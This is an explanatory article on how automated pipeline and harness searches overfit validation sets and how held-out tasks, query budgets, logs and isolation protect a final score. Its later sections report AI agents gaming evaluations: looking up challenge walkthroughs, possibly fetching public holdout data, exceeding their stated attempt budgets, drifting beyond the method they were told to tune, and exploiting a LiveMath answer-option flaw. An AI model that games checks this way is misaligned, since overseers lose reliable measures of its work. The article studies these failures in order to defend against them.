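| Can't Be Late, cloud scheduling (cost, lower is better) | 92.5 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 87.6 |

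The smaller validation set gave the better test result in all eight comparisons. Some of the differences are small. For example, GEPA's extra point on ARC-AGI is four of 400 test tasks, which could easily be chance. But it would be surprising if all eight comparisons went the same way by chance.

The winning validation score nevertheless becomes less trustworthy. If every candidate had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best score among seven candidates on 200 tasks would be about 4.8 points too high, and the best among 13 on 100 tasks would be about 8.3 points too high. A company can reasonably accept this bias if it wants the best pipeline for its budget and measures the winner on a final test set, but not if it plans to report the validation score.

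Borthwick and colleagues argue that under a tight budget the best size for a validation set tends towards zero. Their system, RoboPhD, has no validation set. In each round, three candidates compete on 20 randomly drawn training tasks, and the system updates their ratings as in chess. A single round is a weak test, because if the true accuracies were 70%, 69% and 68%, the best candidate would win only 45% of the time. But the ratings combine results from about 21 rounds.

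RoboPhD beat both rivals on three of the four benchmarks, but it differs from the rivals in other ways, so this doesn't establish that validation sets are a waste. For example, RoboPhD tests and revises each new candidate before the candidate competes. Without this step, its score on DocFinQA fell from 50.4% to 41.2%, below Autoresearch's 48.2%. Two of the benchmarks also supplied more than 6,500 training tasks, so most rounds used tasks that the search had never seen, which is close to using fresh data every time. A company with 500 tasks in total would soon have to reuse them.

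### What separates mild cases from severe ones

The studies differ most obviously in the number of validation tasks. Bertran, Roth and Wu used at least 5,000 examples and found little overfitting with scores alone, while the searches that lost a large part of their gain mostly had between 10 and a few hundred tasks. Hu and Tang found that a larger validation set removed the overstatement for GEPA, which is evidence that size is part of the cause.

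Overfitting also depends on what the search can read, especially when it is writing a prompt or a harness. An image classifier learns from the training data, so validation scores can only steer the choice between recipes, many of which already work on other datasets. But a prompt or a harness contains whatever the optimizer writes into it, so an optimizer that has read the validation tasks can include rules that fit only those tasks, or even their answers. Lin and colleagues isolated this effect and found it to be modest, about 1.2 points. In the stress test, which is the extreme case, agents could train directly on the labels.

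The engineering agents had a different problem, which was that their scoring procedures varied between candidates and sometimes contained bugs. Hiding the tasks from such an agent doesn't help if it still computes its own score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed most of the damage by scoring every candidate the same way on the same data, even though the search used that data for 72 hours.

The share of a measured gain that holds up on new data depends on how much real improvement was possible. Kitharidis and colleagues evolved programs from a language model's first attempt, which left obvious room for improvement, and most of the measured gain was real. When a pipeline is already good and the remaining improvements are smaller than the noise in its score, the same search will mostly select changes that scored well by chance.

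## How should a pipeline search use held-out tasks, and what will the score not show?

With only 500 tasks, no mechanism can give a useful guarantee for a validation score that has steered a long search. The company can avoid needing one if the validation set only picks the winner and a separate final test set measures it:

1. Check the tasks, then divide them into 150 open search tasks, 100 validation tasks and 250 final test tasks.
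2. Store the validation and test tasks where the optimizer can't reach them.
3. Before the search starts, write down how many validation queries it may make (20 in this example), what each reply will contain, and how to choose the winner.
4. Let the optimizer see everything about its attempts at the search tasks. When a candidate looks promising, the optimizer submits it for validation and learns only whether it beat the best so far.
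5. Log every query, including any that people make.
6. After the search, score the winner and the starting version once on the final test tasks.
7. Release the used test tasks as search tasks, and collect new ones before the next search.

### Dividing the tasks

The final test set gets half the tasks because the company will act on its result. With 250 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a single score extends 8.6 points either side. Comparing the winner with the starting version on the same tasks is more precise. If their results differ on 40 of the 250, a sign test, which treats each disagreement as a coin flip, requires the winner to be right on at least 27 of the 40 to reach the usual 5% significance level, a net gain of 14 tasks, or 5.6 points. With 100 test tasks and 16 disagreements, the winner would need 13 of the 16, a gain of 10 points. Confirming a gain of 3 points would take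 at least about 700 test tasks.

The 100 validation tasks give a noisy score. If 20 candidates were equally good and made independent errors, the top scorer's score would be about 8.6 points too high. The company shouldn't report that score, but it can still use it to choose a candidate. *VERSE* used 50 validation tasks, and the harness with the best validation score matched or beat the last harness on test tasks in 15 of 18 runs, by up to 6.8 points. A larger validation set would leave less computing power for trying candidates, which hurt the searches that Borthwick and colleagues tested.

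Published splits vary a lot. *VERSE* divided its software tasks into 110 for training, 50 for validation and 108 for testing. *HarnessCompass* (2026) split the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into 50 for the search and 450 for the final score. The larger test set makes the final score more precise, but the search has to choose its winner using tasks it has already used.

Related tasks, such as all questions about one document, should go into the same part of the split. In *VERSE*, the main test tasks come from software projects that don't appear in the training or validation sets. The researchers also ran each test task's official solution through their grader and dropped two of 110 tasks because the solution failed.

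Agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* searched just as well with one-bit replies, so limiting replies to one bit is a precaution that should do little harm to the search. Many systems return more than that. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) returns only aggregate validation results, while the list of fixed and broken validation tasks in *VERSE* can carry up to 79 bits. The final test score remains valid either way, because the search never uses the test tasks, but detailed replies make it easier for the search to pick a candidate that does well only on the validation set.

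### The query budget and the log

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that tests each new version of a model and limits how many versions can be tested on the same test set. The user sets this limit and how accurate the results must be, and the system calculates how many labelled examples the test set needs. Developers learn only whether a version passed. When the limit is reached, the system prompts the user for a new test set.

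For 32 versions, an error of 5 points and 99.99% reliability, the system requires 6,279 examples, because 32 pass-or-fail replies can form 2³² histories. A stricter setting retires the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then every reply has been "fail", so each query has only one possible history before it, and the same formula gives about 2,500 examples. Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many users because an engineer could label an example in two seconds, but writing a reference answer to a customer's question takes much longer.

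The mechanism that answers queries about the held-out tasks should enforce the query budget. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had the coding agent Claude Code rewrite a script that combines professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent could change the script but not the program that scored it. Shin budgeted about 200 attempts for each of three searches, but the searches made 232, 228 and 201 attempts. The instructions stated the limit, and an outer program checked it only between sessions. If the mechanism stops replying after the 20th query, a search can't exceed a budget of 20.

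Shin's log recorded the score and outcome of all 661 attempts, with a short description of each. The agent was told to tune one forecasting method and not to combine it with others, but it was also encouraged to try "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. As gains became harder to find, all three searches moved beyond the original method, a change that the final scores alone would not have shown.

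A log also shows how many queries were made, which any later correction needs to take into account. It has to include queries by people, because a developer who looks up a validation score and then edits the prompt is part of the search. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, recommends recording who accessed the test data, under what conditions and with what summary results. The record should include results that the developer never reported to the agency.

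### Scoring once, then retiring the tasks

Shin's final test covered 36 quarters, from 2017 to 2025. The table compares each search's final script with a simple average of the forecasts.

| Search | Forecast error on the search data | Forecast error on the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
| Run 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| Run 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

The third script looked better than the first on the search data, but its holdout result showed that the search score was misleading. The holdout results are weaker evidence for the other two scripts, because with so few quarters neither improvement was statistically significant.

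If the company's winner fails its final test, the company shouldn't adjust the prompt and try again on the same 250 tasks, because that would turn them into a validation set. It can instead release them to the optimizer, as Renggli and colleagues suggest, which gives the next search 400 open tasks. The old validation tasks also need replacing, because the first winner carries information about them.

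For organisations that can't collect a new test set every time, the FDA recommends drawing each test set at random from a growing pool, limiting how often any case is used, and retiring cases from outdated equipment. It also asks developers to report scores on reused and new cases separately. Suppose a pipeline got 80% on 150 reused tasks and 72% on 100 new ones. The 8-point gap could be a sign of tuning to the old tasks, but its standard error is 5.6 points, so chance could easily explain it too.

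### Why the guarantee needs real isolation

An agent that opens the answer file bypasses the mechanism and learns all 100 validation answers at once. The log still contains only 20 one-bit replies, but bounds on the search no longer hold. Telling the agent not to look isn't enough. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, the surrounding software enforced the limits by letting agents reach the validation data only by calling an evaluation program.

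Shin points out that a coding agent with internet access could download or reconstruct the holdout. This was a real risk here because official growth figures are public. Shin assembled the holdout only after the searches had ended, so the agent's working directory never contained it. But the figures were still online, so this precaution doesn't replace the other safeguards Shin lists, such as disabling internet access and restricting file permissions. The case study doesn't report that any agent tried to get the data.

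The company can go further by taking its 250 final test tasks from questions customers ask after the search ends. No file or website could have contained those questions during the search.

Agents do use such openings. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found models looking up walkthroughs for cybersecurity challenges and newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. In guidance from late 2025, CAISI says it is moving its coding evaluations fully offline. Its cybersecurity evaluations still allow models to install software packages and visit approved sites, because some legitimate solutions need that access. CAISI also recommends removing leftovers that reveal solutions, such as a project's edit history, and preventing agents from editing files the grader uses. A US government testing programme launched in July 2026 gives developers no access to its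 datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

### Exploits that work on every task

A final test shows how well a graded score carries over to new tasks from the same source, but not whether the grades are right. In the earlier example, the grader accepts any reply containing the reference answer, and the new prompt makes the model list twenty guesses. Suppose the starting version answers 70% of questions correctly and gets credit for exactly those answers. With the new prompt, only 68% of replies answer the question properly, but 88% get credit.

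The new version will score about 88% on each fresh set of 250 tasks. With 10,000 fresh tasks, the confidence interval's half-width shrinks to 1.4 points, but the interval is still centred on 88%. Testing on more tasks therefore makes the company more confident in the score without reducing its 20-point error.

Reading the credited replies would reveal the problem quickly. Of every 88, 20 are wrong, so a random sample of 20 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one wrong reply. CAISI uses several AI models to read transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to check. The models were more reliable when given the intended solution to each task. CAISI also suggests using scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about.

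Fresh tasks do expose an exploit that doesn't work on them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses this to measure cheating. It plants a shortcut in the public data, leaves it out of the held-out data, and measures the difference in scores. The company's fresh questions, however, go through the same faulty grader, so an exploit of that grader can still raise the score on them.

### What Harness-Delta Attribution found

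*Harness-Delta Attribution*, from October 2026, shows how often real searches find tricks that fresh tasks can't expose. The researchers took harnesses that automatic search had improved and split each gain into three parts:

- **Overfitting** is the score that the new harness loses when the researchers disable its benchmark-specific shortcuts.
- **Test-time scaling** is the score that the old harness gains when it can use as much computing power per task as the new one.
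- The **remainder** is an upper limit on the real improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected.

The study covered 25 combinations of search method, model and benchmark, and 21 of them had a statistically significant gain on the search tasks. In those 21, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing power for 14%. An AI agent looked for the shortcuts, and a person reviewed its findings.

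LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions on research-level mathematics, has a flaw in its answer options. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option says that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven. That option was the right answer all 21 times. All three search methods found this pattern. One produced code that picks the option automatically, and the other two produced instructions that favour it.

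The validation and test questions have the same flaw. With one small model, the evolved harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall test score of 60% is a fair estimate for new LiveMath questions built the same way, but it greatly overstates the system's mathematical ability.

In the household simulation ALFWorld, an exploit survived held-out testing in another way. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the harnesses for five smaller models, and all five reached 100% on the search games. For one model, the final harness was a 503-line program that never called the model and used fixed rules instead, such as a table of where to look for a mug. It won 93.3% of the 120 test games, although 95 of them involved a type of task or a room that was missing from the search games. The paper suggests that Opus already knew the benchmark from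 its training, so its rules also covered cases missing from the search games.

Both cases are better described as exploits than as overfitting, the term the researchers use. The harnesses would do just as well on fresh tasks from these benchmarks, so this is not adaptive overfitting. The "exploit" label is debatable for ALFWorld, because whether a rule counts as cheating depends on what the system is for. A household robot, for example, would benefit from knowing that mugs are often near the coffee machine.

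Choosing the harness by validation score raised the average test score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.8 on LiveMath. But it lowered the test score in six of the 16 settings where the researchers tried it.

A score on fresh tasks also doesn't show whether a design is better or just uses more compute. On a test of creativity, the evolved harness for Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 model calls per task, and giving the old harness a matching budget recovered 49% of the gain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, models averaged 67.4% on Terminal-Bench with an evolved harness, but 72.3% with the original harness when they made five attempts and picked the best themselves. Developers can check for this by giving the starting version the same budget before crediting the search.

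### Other assumptions behind the score

**Deployment tasks may differ from the test tasks.** Suppose the winning pipeline gets 76% on the final test, and the company then launches a product that accounts for 30% of new questions. If the pipeline gets only 40% of those right, its overall accuracy is about 65%. The test score was still valid for the old mix of questions.

Some improvements carry over to different tasks. *VERSE* searched only on Python projects and then tested on newer tasks in five programming languages. The best evolved harness solved 37.9% of the 87 tasks in the other four languages, compared with 25.3% for the starting harness. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also tested on five benchmarks that the first stage of its search never used. Once a pipeline is in use, the company can detect this problem by keeping the pipeline fixed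 and scoring it on a new sample of customer questions every month.

**The model may have memorised the tasks.** This can raise scores on the search, validation and test sets alike, so keeping the test set out of the search won't reveal it. Shin raises this concern about the growth forecasts, because a model trained in 2025 or 2026 may have learned how the economy developed after 2017. Shin therefore calls the holdout results a guardrail, not proof. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* recommends the most direct check, which is to test on data collected after the model's training ended.

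**The pipeline may search more widely in use than it did in the test.** Some pipelines write several answers to each question and return the one that an automatic scorer ranks highest. Fitas (2026), in *The geometry of AI validation*, shows that testing such a pipeline with a few answers per question can reveal little about its accuracy with many. If f(u) is the probability that an answer at score percentile u is correct, the accuracy of the best of n independent answers is

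θₙ = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · f(u) du.

As n grows, the chosen answer is more likely to come from the very top of the score distribution. The best-scoring of eight answers is in the top 1% only 8% of the time, but the best-scoring of 100 is there 63% of the time. If most answers in the top 1% are wrong, a test with eight answers will show little of the problem, while a pipeline that generates 100 will often return one of those wrong answers.

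Fitas applied this to programs written by a small language model. Even when the exact accuracy was known for every number of answers from one to eight, the accuracy for 100 answers could have been anywhere between 18.6% and 99.2%. It was actually 71.5%. The small tests can't rule out the extremes, though Fitas doesn't suggest they are likely. Averages can also hide harm to particular tasks. On 127 school mathematics problems, going from one answer to 4,096 raised a model's average accuracy from 76.8% to 88.2%, but accuracy fell on 14 of the problems, by 48 points on one of them.

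The simplest check is to test the pipeline with as many answers per question as it will use in practice. A company that hasn't settled on a number can store each answer's rank and have people judge mainly the high-ranked ones. In simulated audits with 500 such judgments on the programming tasks, the largest error for any number of answers from one to 100 stayed within 6.0 points 95% of the time, compared with 14.3 points when the judgments were spread evenly. This method assumes the answers are independent and the scorer doesn't change.
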